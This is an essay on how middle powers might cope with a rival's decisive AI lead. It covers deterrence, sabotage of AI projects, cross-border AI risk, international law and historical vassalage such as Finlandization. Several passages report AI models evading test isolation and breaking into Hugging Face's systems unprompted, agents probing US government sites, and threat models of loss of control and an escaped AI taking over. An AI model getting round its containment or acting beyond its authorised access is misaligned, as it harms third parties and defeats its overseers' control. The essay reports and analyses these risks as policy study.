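The argument from physics holds for Britain too, but the argument from numbers is much weaker. An attacker trying to disarm Russia would have to destroy its submarines as well as missile trucks and silos spread across a continent. To disarm Britain in a surprise attack, it might only need to find and destroy one submarine at sea and destroy the others in port. It could also watch for that submarine as it left its base in Scotland. The US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches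 of sea.

Other advances threaten Britain and France less. Pimpale cites a 2017 finding by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that missiles had become far more precise than Cold War missiles. Precise missiles can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion and little fallout, which might reduce deaths in a disarming attack from millions to tens of thousands. Galileo, in *The Erosion of Mutual Vulnerability*, argues that long-range conventional weapons are also undermining confidence that nuclear forces would survive. Both developments might make leaders more willing to attack, but Britain and France have no silos, and precise missiles cannot hit submarines that have not been located.

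### Missile defence and its cost

A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the US and Russia or China, at around 20 times the speed of sound. In that time a defender has to detect the missile, tell its warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. An attacker can usually add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors. Winter-Levy says the US is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

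Pimpale thinks AI could make such a system affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defending costs more than attacking. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defending would cost less. He argues this from the large share of aerospace companies' spending that goes to thinking and paperwork. At two rocket companies, research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration made up another 21 to 22 percent.

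These numbers don't fully support Pimpale's conclusion. If AI made research and administration free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of the total, so the product would be two or three times cheaper. Pimpale expects about a tenfold saving, because AI could also do some of the engineering involved in production and make components cheaper. But in his example, a tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's cost to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving.

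The economic dominance that Davidson and Sytsma describe could also eventually let a leading state undermine deterrence, even if missile defence still cost more than the missiles it had to stop. If the state's economy were 100 times the size of Britain's, it could spend $10 on missile defence for every $1 Britain spent on missiles, and that spending would take up only a tenth as large a share of its economy. Britain would still have alternatives, such as delivering a weapon by underwater drone, and would have years of warning while the defences were built.

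### Cyberattacks and the decision to strike

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command systems. An attacker might disable early-warning systems or delay orders, which would give it more time to find submarines. But nuclear states use several separate networks, some not digital, and will use AI to defend them. The attacker would have to test its malware on an imperfect copy, because a test on the real network could look like the start of a war.

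Even if its information seemed perfect, a president who ordered a disarming strike would risk losing American cities if the AI system had missed any weapons. The US had a nuclear monopoly for several years after 1945 and did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union. This is some evidence that leaders hold back, although the US of the 1940s had few bombs and could not have prevented a long war in Europe.

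Very fast AI progress would make all of this more dangerous, because defenders need time to build decoys and change their patrols, and an intelligence explosion might leave them too little. They would notice thousands of new satellites or drones, but they might miss that the leading state had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

Fear of such a breakthrough could cause harm even if the breakthrough never came. Governments might let lower-ranking officers launch weapons, or might plan to fire at the first warning, and both would make an accidental war more likely.

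### Threatening the AI project itself

A state that expected its deterrent to fail might try to stop the rival's AI development first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that no superpower will accept a large disadvantage in AI. They reason that a rival that built superintelligence could threaten everyone else if it controlled the system, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They conclude that other states will disable any project that gets too close, and that each superpower, knowing this, should hold back from a bid for dominance. They call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM).

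A rival could sabotage the leading state's AI projects, starting with hacking and escalating to attacks on data centres. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a rival might risk a physical attack. If it believes that superintelligence would make its nuclear weapons useless, waiting would leave it permanently insecure, whereas a limited strike might lead only to a limited war.

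A middle power that wanted to take part in sabotaging another state's AI project would need to know how far the project had got, be able to damage it, and survive the response. Britain has capable intelligence and cyber agencies, and its nuclear weapons might discourage an all-out military response. But it works closely with American intelligence and relies on American missiles, so it could much more easily help the US sabotage a Chinese project than sabotage an American one. Germany, Japan and South Korea could attempt cyber sabotage but have no nuclear weapons to limit the retaliation. A group of countries could share the risk, for example through a self-defence clause in a treaty.

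The threat of sabotage would also be less mutual between Britain and the US than between the US and China. The US and China can each damage the other's AI project, which gives both a reason to accept restraint. Britain has no comparable project to give up in exchange. The US could respond to British sabotage by withdrawing models, chips and military support, which would hurt Britain more than the US.

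*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence is worth considering but probably could not stop AI progress permanently. It also warns that if developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain. For a middle power with few conventional missiles that could reach American or Chinese data centres, that threat might have to be nuclear.

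### Why a nuclear red line on AI research is hard to draw

An invasion is a fairly clear red line. Everyone can see an army cross a border, and a country about to lose its independence has little to gain by holding back. Automating AI research involves no comparably clear threshold. Suppose Britain announced that it would use nuclear weapons if an American company automated its AI research. The company might let AI do half of the work one year, 60 percent six months later and 70 percent after that. British officials would struggle to measure these figures, and no single increase would seem worth a nuclear war.

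A nuclear strike would also be far too large a punishment for the offence. If Britain destroyed an American city over a research project that had not yet harmed anyone, it would invite its own destruction. The US would probably not believe the threat, so it would not stop the research. Britain's stated policy reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances of self-defence", including the defence of its NATO allies.

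Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about detecting when a state crosses the line. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI, so inspectors could verify an agreement not to start one. Verification would work less well if superintelligence emerged gradually from ordinary commercial models. Better detection also would not make a nuclear response any more proportionate.

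A state can also make smaller threats, such as putting its forces on alert and raising the risk of an accident. The side that cared more might win the resulting standoff. But a middle power would have to start the standoff early, while the danger was still speculative and its own public might not support the risk. Pimpale warns that intervention would be too late once the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI. Non-nuclear measures, such as withholding chipmaking equipment or agreeing on remote shutdown switches for data centres, would be easier to threaten in proportion to each step.

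### Conventional attacks and gradual pressure

Nuclear weapons have not prevented smaller attacks, even on nuclear forces. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both countries used only conventional weapons. The same year, Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. A leading state might therefore sink a patrol ship or disable a power grid without provoking nuclear retaliation.

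Conventional forces give a government an option other than surrendering or threatening nuclear war. They can also make a country very hard to rule after a defeat. Winter-Levy notes that the US lost to much weaker opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its technological dominance. That precedent may not hold, because American soldiers died in those wars and the wars were expensive, whereas an occupier with robot soldiers and a far larger economy would lose fewer people and could bear the expense more easily. Many middle powers also depend on the US for their conventional weapons. The Belgian and Dutch air forces, for example, are replacing older combat aircraft with the American F-35A.

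A leading state may be able to coerce others without attacking them. If the United States held the lead, it could ask Britain to drop a tax on American technology companies, then to adopt American rules for AI, and later to vote with it at the United Nations, each time hinting that access to the best models depended on the answer. Britain could refuse without fearing an invasion, but its nuclear-armed submarines would not reduce the economic cost of refusing.

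## Exposure to catastrophe from another country's AI

A leading state could also accidentally do other countries enormous harm. If an American laboratory lost control of a very capable AI system, Britain and Japan would be in danger along with the United States. Britain's nuclear submarines cannot deter an accident, and neither country would have had a say in whether to build the system.

Economists call this kind of problem an *externality*, a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The usual example is factory smoke.

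### Why a leading state accepts more risk

Suppose an AI project has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which every state loses 100, so each state's expected loss is 5. The leading state gains 20 from the project, for an average net gain of 15. A bystander state gains 2, from cheaper imports and some access to the models, for an average net loss of 3. These numbers are invented, but the leader's and the bystander's outcomes will diverge like this whenever the danger is spread more evenly than the gain.

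The leading state would accept any risk below 20 percent, while the bystander would accept only a risk below 2 percent. If the risk is between 2 and 20 percent, the two governments will disagree about whether it is acceptable, even if they agree on how large it is.

A leader that is itself in danger will take some care, but less than other countries would like. Suppose the leader stands to gain 20 from its AI and a bystander stands to gain 2, and each percentage point of catastrophic risk subtracts 1 from both. Extra safety testing would cut the risk from 5 to 3 percent, but the delay would reduce everyone's gains by 15 percent. The leader would skip the testing, because it would lower its net gain from 15 to 14 (17 − 3). The bystander would be better off with the testing, which would shrink its net loss from 3 to 1.3 (1.7 − 3 = −1.3).

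The leader could pay bystanders 3 each to accept the risk, but paying five of them would use up its entire gain of 15. With more than five bystanders, the project makes the world as a whole worse off, but the leader still has a reason to go ahead.

The US has less reason to hold back if China would build the same system anyway, because the US would then become a bystander and end up at −3. The other bystanders are at −3 whoever builds it, so American restraint alone wouldn't help them. Katzke and Futerman say the superpowers are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather both held back but will race if it expects the other to. With the numbers above, a superpower with even odds of winning expects to gain 11 (half of 20 plus half of 2), so it would prefer a joint halt only if the risk were above 11 percent, while a middle power would prefer one at any risk above 2 percent.

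### How the harm could arrive

| Route | What a middle power can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an AI system | Secure its networks, watch for rogue AI agents, shut down computers on its own soil | Make a foreign laboratory contain its models, or stop a system far more capable than its own defences |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Fix its software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile vaccines | Set the safeguards on foreign models, or recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded |
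| War between racing powers | Refuse to host likely targets, store food and fuel | Prevent the war, or keep its trade going during it |
| Accidents in shared infrastructure | Keep backups and second suppliers, practise working offline | Inspect or repair foreign systems that everyone uses |

Katzke and Futerman link loss of control to decisive advantage, though they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control. An ally that bets on an American victory is therefore also betting that the US will keep control of the winning system and avoid a war with China while developing it.

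A small loss of control over AI has already harmed a third party. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal test of the company's models' hacking ability, run with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to target it, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and the models could as easily have broken into an organization in another country, such as a hospital in Osaka.

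Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. Middle powers can at least pool their defences, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that they are stronger together.

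In a war over AI, countries that had hosted American data centres to gain leverage could find that the same buildings drew an attack.

Shared infrastructure can fail without war or malice. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world. AI agents that manage cloud services for many countries could cause a similar failure, though the CrowdStrike outage didn't involve frontier AI.

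### Who decided in 2026

The leading companies slowed down in 2026, and they decided for themselves when and how. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Associated Press reported the pause on 26 September, about halfway through. Its report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI therefore both set the condition for restarting and judged when it had met it.

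OpenAI had warned the US agencies whose websites its agents had probed. President Trump, who had agreed that week with China's Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers, said the US would not be "putting on brakes". Two days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

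Anthropic followed in November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He instead wants legislation to require risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits.

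These decisions probably made other countries a little safer, and the companies made them without being forced by any government. That counts against a crude version of the externality argument, in which a leader ignores everyone else's safety. But the companies could have chosen otherwise. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Canadians who share this worry cannot vote in elections for the US Congress, which could regulate Anthropic.

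Other governments have some power over this risk. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some American models before release, but only with the companies' voluntary agreement. The EU's AI Act obliges companies that sell the most capable models in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but it probably doesn't cover a research model that nobody intends to sell there. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the outside assessors it admitted in November as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, none of which is a government body.

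### What allies learned about the cryptographic weaknesses

The US government was much more involved in handling a discovery that became public in December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are keeping their methods and exact discovery dates secret, so outsiders cannot tell how long the US government knew before anyone else.

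The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive American systems to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, a newer type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say it doesn't have the same weaknesses.

Britain had some warning. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that its National Cyber Security Centre heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but said that questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA". Britain gets this kind of access through a close intelligence alliance with the US that does not include Germany or Japan. Germany's cyber agency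 also recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe cryptography (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), but it isn't clear how much Washington had told it. Cloudflare's chief executive said his firm had received a briefing (*NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately*, YAC News, 2026), so a private American company may have known more than most governments.

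Such secrecy is reasonable because each extra government that knows the details gives attackers another place to steal them from. But the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and a flaw in encryption that Germany still uses would help it intercept German communications. There is no public evidence that the US has exploited these flaws, but German officials would have to trust that it hasn't.

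Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Cryptographers in every country could read about them on the same day, but neither attack affected systems in use. The December flaws concerned systems that were in use, and most of the world got a warning without details. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that nobody had said which standards were affected, or whether the flaws broke them or only weakened them. Rumours spread that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

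Britain apparently had very little control over what the world was told, but it and other countries could still protect themselves by changing their encryption. Whitehouse said post-quantum methods already cover about 70 percent of British internet traffic, and Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

### What international law offers

The best-known legal precedent on cross-border harm concerns a privately owned smelter at Trail, in Canada, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State in the 1920s and 1930s. An arbitration tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such damage in another state, if the damage is serious and shown by "clear and convincing" evidence. Canada had to pay damages, and the smelter had to limit its emissions but kept running.

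Courts have since developed this into a general *no-harm rule*. A state must take reasonable care to prevent significant harm to other countries from activities on its territory, including those of private companies, so in principle the rule could apply to OpenAI. However, it doesn't ban risky activities. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly before authorising a pulp mill on their shared river, but the court still let the mill operate.

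A middle power would find it even harder to stop a training run through the courts. It would need strong evidence of a danger that experts dispute, and the company would hold most of that evidence. It would also need a court that could hear the case, and neither the US nor China accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction.

Draft articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001 fit AI somewhat better, because they explicitly cover a low probability of disastrous harm. They call for risk assessment, notification and consultation in advance. But they are not a binding treaty, and they cover only harm through "physical consequences". They also let a state go ahead if consultation fails, as long as it takes the other states' interests into account.

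Nuclear law has a firmer duty to share information. After the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station two days later. Within months, governments adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that may spread dangerous radiation across borders. A similar rule for AI would have given other governments a right to hear about an incident like the one at Hugging Face, but not to stop the test beforehand. Prompt notice might also be of little use if nobody could switch the system off.

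The US has taken steps towards an AI incident hotline with China, a move Amodei welcomes, but not with its allies. Middle powers that want a veto would have to negotiate one, either through a treaty to halt superintelligence or through seats in the governance of a project.

### Whether AI also protects bystanders

The example so far leaves out the dangers that advanced AI might reduce. Suppose the leader's AI also cuts every state's risk of some other catastrophe, such as a natural pandemic, from 6 percent to 2 percent. If that catastrophe would also cause a loss of 100, the protection is worth 4 to the bystander. Its expected payoff rises from −3 to +1, so it should want the project to go ahead.

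Cybersecurity offers some support for this, since Project Glasswing helped foreign organisations as well as American ones. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August a group of companies including OpenAI and Anthropic predicted more numerous and complicated AI-aided attacks, but said that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up for years. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window" and expects it to be brief. These companies sell such tools, but the cryptography case fits their argument, since an attacker might otherwise have found the flaws first.

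The leading state can deny middle powers the protection its AI offers much more easily than it can contain the danger from AI. The June order cut foreign partners off from Mythos 5 but did not protect them from an attacker with a comparable model.

Others, including Trump, think the danger is overstated, and the 2026 incidents give this view some support. The US agencies whose sites OpenAI's agents had probed reported no damage and no leak of private information, and the rumours about encryption were much worse than anything officials confirmed. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.5 percent, the bystander would have a net gain of 1.5 even without extra protection. But small incidents are weak evidence about rare disasters, and OpenAI took its own seriously enough to stop training. A middle power also doesn't need to be very pessimistic to object, since a 3 percent risk is enough in the example.

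A larger share of the gains would make the bystander less likely to object. If it gained 6 instead of 2, it would benefit on balance at a 5 percent risk, although its people would be in as much danger as before.

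## Protectorates, client states and Finlandization as models

A state that can neither veto a stronger state's decisions nor deter it by force has to live with it on some terms, and those terms have varied widely. Finland bordered the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and remained a democracy with a market economy. Hungary, which signed a treaty with Moscow a few weeks before Finland did, became a communist dictatorship. Whether a middle power could expect Finland's terms from a state with a decisive AI lead depends on why Finland got them.

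### What the weaker state gives up

Forms of vassalage differ in what the weaker state loses. Writers use the terms loosely, and some countries fit more than one.

| Status | Foreign policy and defence | Domestic law | Choice of government | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlandization | Keeps its own army, but avoids opposing the stronger state or joining its rivals | Keeps it, with self-censorship | Holds free elections, but the stronger state can block some coalitions | Finland, 1948–1991 |
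| Protectorate | The protector controls most of both | Mostly keeps it | Holds elections, but the protector may intervene | Cuba, 1902–1934 |
| Client state | Follows its patron | Keeps it formally | The patron helps a friendly group stay in power | Nicaragua in the 1910s |
| Satellite | Follows orders within the patron's bloc | Copies the patron's system | The patron decides who rules | Hungary after 1948 |

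The American political scientist David Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, puts such relationships on a continuous scale of hierarchy, defined by how many of a weaker state's actions a dominant state can regulate. In a sphere of influence, the dominant state can only forbid alliances with other great powers. In a protectorate, it regulates broad areas of security policy, and in an empire it regulates most things. An AI access agreement that only barred a country from buying Chinese chips would rank low. One that also let American officials write the country's AI laws and control its army's software would rank much higher.

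Lake's count can mislead, because a country that still controls 95 of 100 policies might have lost the five it cared about most. He also counts only commands that the weaker state accepts as legitimate in exchange for protection and order. *Escape from the State of Nature* (Lake 2007) found that states in such relationships spend significantly less of their income on defence, but are also more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars.

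Client states work through indirect rule, in which a friendly group inside the weaker state adopts the policies its patron prefers and the patron supports that group in return (Lake, *Indirect Rule*). Lake's slides for a 2020 talk, *How to Run an Empire*, contrast two leaders who worked closely with Washington: Adolfo Díaz, a president of Nicaragua, and Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor. A small friendly group, as in Nicaragua, has to rule autocratically, while a large one, as in West Germany, can win elections, and the relationship looks voluntary.

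Indirect rule also has drawbacks for the patron. Fordham, reviewing Lake's book, notes that keeping an ally in power can be expensive, that the ally may drag its patron into unwanted conflicts, and that the local opposition tends to become hostile to the patron.

### Finland and the Soviet Union

Stalin tried twice during the Second World War to destroy the Finnish state and failed, according to *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, an essay on the history of Finlandization. Finland still lost the war. The defeat left it with more than 400,000 refugees from the territory it gave up and with reparations that averaged over 2 percent of national output a year from 1944 to 1952, according to the US Library of Congress's Country Studies. Moscow also kept Finland out of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe.

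On 22 February 1948, Stalin's *Letter to the State President of Finland, Paasikivi* proposed a mutual assistance treaty and cited the ones Hungary and Romania had signed. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia the same month, and by March there were rumours of a coup in Helsinki, where a communist ran the interior ministry. President Juho Kusti Paasikivi brought troops into the capital. He also made it clear to Moscow that it would have to use force, not just pressure.

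The treaty signed on 6 April was much milder than Hungary's. Finland promised to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on Finland, or on the Soviet Union through Finland. Soviet troops could enter only after the two governments agreed that a threat existed. A press report from Helsinki, *Finns Conclude Ten-Year Military Pact with Russia*, added that Finnish troops would defend only Finnish territory and that the treaty provided for no Soviet bases. The Soviet Union already had a base near Helsinki under the earlier peace terms, and kept it until 1956. In July, Finnish voters cut the communist-led alliance from 51 seats to 38, and no communist served in government again until 1966.

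Moscow gained more influence in 1958, when it objected to a new coalition led by the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm. It left its ambassador's post in Helsinki empty and held up trade talks. President Urho Kekkonen, who disliked the coalition himself, gave way, and a government acceptable to Moscow took over. Paasikivi had kept an earlier Social Democratic government in office despite similar complaints.

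In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union made its only request for military consultations under the treaty, citing threatening moves by West Germany and NATO in the Baltic. Kekkonen met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and persuaded him to drop the request. In return, Finland promised to keep a close watch on security in northern Europe, as Möttölä explains in *From Aspiration to Consummation and Transition* (2021). Kekkonen's main opponent in the coming presidential election withdrew during the crisis, so Moscow also got the president it preferred. In the 1970s, Finland refused a Soviet request for joint military exercises.

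Finns also censored themselves. Their government stayed officially silent when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher turned down Solzhenitsyn's *Gulag Archipelago*, although it had published another of his books about the Soviet camps in 1963. Finns who criticised this deference risked being dismissed as unpatriotic.

Finland nevertheless built its economy on western trade. In 1973 it signed a free trade agreement with the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the EU, and balanced it with a much less useful agreement with the Soviet economic bloc. Finnish democracy suffered as a result. The same year, parliament extended Kekkonen's term by four years without an election, partly to reassure Moscow about the EEC deal. He was president for 25 years in all.

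*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* argues that the Finns limited their own sovereignty more than the Soviets did, because they rarely tested what Moscow would tolerate. When they did set limits, Moscow backed down. The argument is hard to confirm, since Finnish leaders may have stood firm only where they expected to succeed. But the same habit could easily develop in countries that depend on American AI. A British government might drop a planned tax on American technology companies before anyone in Washington complained.

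### Cuba, Canada and the United Arab Emirates

Cuba got worse terms than Finland. American troops occupied the island after the war with Spain in 1898, and in 1901 the US made their departure conditional on Cuba adding a US law, the Platt Amendment, to its constitution. The amendment restricted Cuba's treaties and public debt, required it to provide land for American naval bases, and allowed the US to intervene to preserve Cuban independence or maintain an adequate government.

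The US governed Cuba again from 1906 to 1909, after a revolt over a disputed election. Cubans still elected their presidents, but a party that lost an election could hope to regain power by provoking an American intervention. The two countries cancelled most of the arrangement in 1934, though the US kept its base at Guantánamo Bay.

The two treaties differed most in who decided when outside forces could enter. Finland's required both governments to agree, while Cuba's let the US decide alone. An AI agreement that let Washington take over a partner's data centres whenever it judged them unsafe would have the same defect as the Platt Amendment.

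Canada is a closer model for Japan or Germany. It has its own laws, elections and foreign policy, and it stayed out of the Iraq war in 2003. But it has tied its economy and defence closely to the US, which has made it very prosperous but easy to pressure. Samson (2026), in *What Canada Knows About American Power*, traces this pressure back to the nineteenth century. In 1864 the US Congress moved to end a trade treaty with Canada because it no longer served the national interest, and in July 2026 the Trump administration gave the same reason for not renewing the current one. It then threatened new tariffs unless Canada put American alcohol back on its shelves, changed its dairy quotas and dropped its own retaliatory tariffs on cars. The talks failed, and Canada sought closer ties with the EU.

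Canada could refuse, so it is not a vassal by the usual definition, but it has less freedom in defence. The Stimson Center points out that Canada can argue with Washington but cannot act as if it were outside the continental defence system it helps run. Canadian strategists have long worried about this. In *Defence Against Help*, Lackenbauer discusses one response, which is for a small ally to defend itself well enough that its protector has no reason to do so uninvited. Samson expects more American export controls on AI and asks whether Washington will see any interest in treating allies better than adversaries.

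The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no defence treaty with the US, so it can rely on Washington for security while building economic ties with Beijing. This helped it strike a favourable deal on AI. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) calls the UAE "a valued partner, not a vassal state" and describes how it used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The UAE gained access to advanced models and a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

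The UAE obtained this partly by giving up some of its ties with China. Its main AI company, G42, sold its Chinese investments and began removing Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. On Lake's scale, this is a mild restriction, of the sphere-of-influence type. But the option of working with China was one of the UAE's best bargaining assets, so each such concession makes the next negotiation harder.

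### Whether the conditions for autonomy would survive

Four conditions helped Finland keep its autonomy: conquering it would have meant heavy losses, the Soviet Union had a powerful rival, Soviet aims in Finland were limited, and Soviet leaders could not see everything the Finns did.

Lake's slides include a simple model of why the cost of conquest matters. Imagine a scale of policies from 0, which suits the dominant state's local opponents, to 1, which suits the dominant state. The least the dominant state will accept without fighting is

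x = p − c

where p is its chance of winning and c is the cost of the war, as a share of what it would gain by winning. (Lake's version also includes how much the dominant state values the prize, which is set to 1 here.)

Suppose policies are scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the dominant state's ideal. If that state has a 90 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.6, it will settle for a policy of 0.3, which leaves the weaker state a lot of freedom. If AI and robot soldiers raise its chance to 99 percent and cut the cost to 0.04, it will demand 0.95. Lake rates the cost of war to the US as low in the Caribbean before 1932, where Washington often replaced leaders, and high in Europe after 1945. A decisive AI lead would make the cost similarly low in much of the world, though Britain and France could be exceptions for as long as their nuclear submarines remained hidden.

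The Soviet Union also had to consider how the West would react. *Country Studies* reports that it was reluctant to use force in Finland in the tense atmosphere of early 1948. Later, some analysts described a "Nordic balance", in which Soviet pressure on Finland might push Sweden towards NATO. A decisive AI lead would largely remove this protection, because a rival that could not contest the lead could do little to protect other states. However, the US had no equal after 1991, and its allies remained freer than Finland had been. A rival is therefore not always necessary to preserve weaker states' freedom, at least when the strongest state is a democracy that still stands to lose by coercing others.

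Soviet aims in Finland were fairly modest. Moscow mainly wanted to prevent an attack on it through Finnish territory, and Möttölä describes its attitude to a peaceful Nordic region as largely favouring the status quo. An AI lead would not automatically make a state's aims more ambitious. The leading state might ask only that other countries neither build a rival superintelligence nor host its enemies. But checking compliance with the superintelligence ban could require inspectors in every large data centre. A state that could coerce others with little harm to itself might also start to press smaller demands. Washington threatened Canada over dairy quotas and alcohol in 2026, even though a trade war hurt Americans too.

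Finland could also keep some secrets from the Soviet Union. Its army interpreted the treaty as a duty to defend the country against any attack, including one from the east. In the 1970s its commander-in-chief sometimes withheld information even from the president, in case the president gave in to Soviet pressure. According to *The Telegram*, a press column, some Finnish officers secretly passed intelligence to the West. The leading state could make such independence much harder by using AI to analyze intercepted messages and satellite images on a scale no human agency could match.

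Better information might also tempt a dominant state to govern directly. *On the Origins of Direct Rule*, a study of armed groups in eastern Congo, found that the groups first delegated power to village chiefs, then gradually took over taxation and justice themselves. It concludes that indirect rule is a temporary arrangement for rulers who lack information or legitimacy. Villages in Congo differ greatly from countries like Germany or Japan, and AI would not make a foreign ruler legitimate. But if AI let a patron understand a country's economy and politics as well as local ministers do, the patron would need those ministers less.

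A patron could also influence a country through the AI itself. Brookings warns that dependence on American or Chinese AI would expose middle powers' cultural and political systems to decisions made elsewhere. In Finland, individual publishers and editors had to decide what to leave out, and some published critical work anyway. If most of a country's schools, newspapers and ministries relied on one foreign model, its developer could decide what to leave out for all of them at once.

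Limited aims are therefore the condition most likely to survive a decisive lead, and they depend on who governs the leading state.

### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses the term "Vassal's Wager" for the strategy of allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins the race to superintelligence. For the strategy to succeed, the patron has to win, keep control of its AI, avoid a major war with its rivals, and then respect its ally's sovereignty, although nothing would force it to.

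Suppose the patron has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it wins, it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control, then an 80 percent chance of avoiding war, and then a 50 percent chance of respecting its ally. The chance that everything goes well is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16. These numbers are illustrative, but the overall chance can be poor even when the chance at each step is fairly good.

| Outcome | Chance |
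|---|---|
| The patron does not win | 50% |
| The patron gets ahead but loses control of its AI | 10% |
| The patron keeps control, but a major war breaks out | 8% |
| The patron dominates and overrides its ally | 16% |
| The patron dominates and respects its ally | 16% |

An ally that has to follow American orders might still be rich and safe, whereas losing control of superintelligence could kill everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers the possibility that an escaped AI "might itself become the hierarch", which would leave the ally with no human patron to bargain with.

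The four chances also affect one another. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race makes war and loss of control more likely and undermines liberal democracy. If a patron raised its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by racing harder, but its chance of keeping control fell from 80 to 65 percent, the combined chance would drop slightly, to 15.6 percent. If the race also weakened the patron's own democracy, the patron would be less certain to respect its allies.

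One reply to the wager's critics is that the alternatives may be worse. A neutral country does not have to guess the winner, but it still needs whoever wins to keep control, avoid war and leave it alone. With the same numbers, and a 20 percent chance that the winner respects a neutral, its odds are 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 13 percent. Neutrality is the better choice only if the chance that the winner respects a neutral is above 25 percent. Chatham House also says alignment may be the most rational choice for states that face acute security threats, although it describes alignment as a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access.

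Allies might also improve their odds. Forethought recommends that middle powers help the US win and use their leverage while it still needs them against China. If an ally used that period to raise its chance of fair treatment from 50 to 80 percent, the wager's overall chance of success would rise from 16 to about 26 percent.

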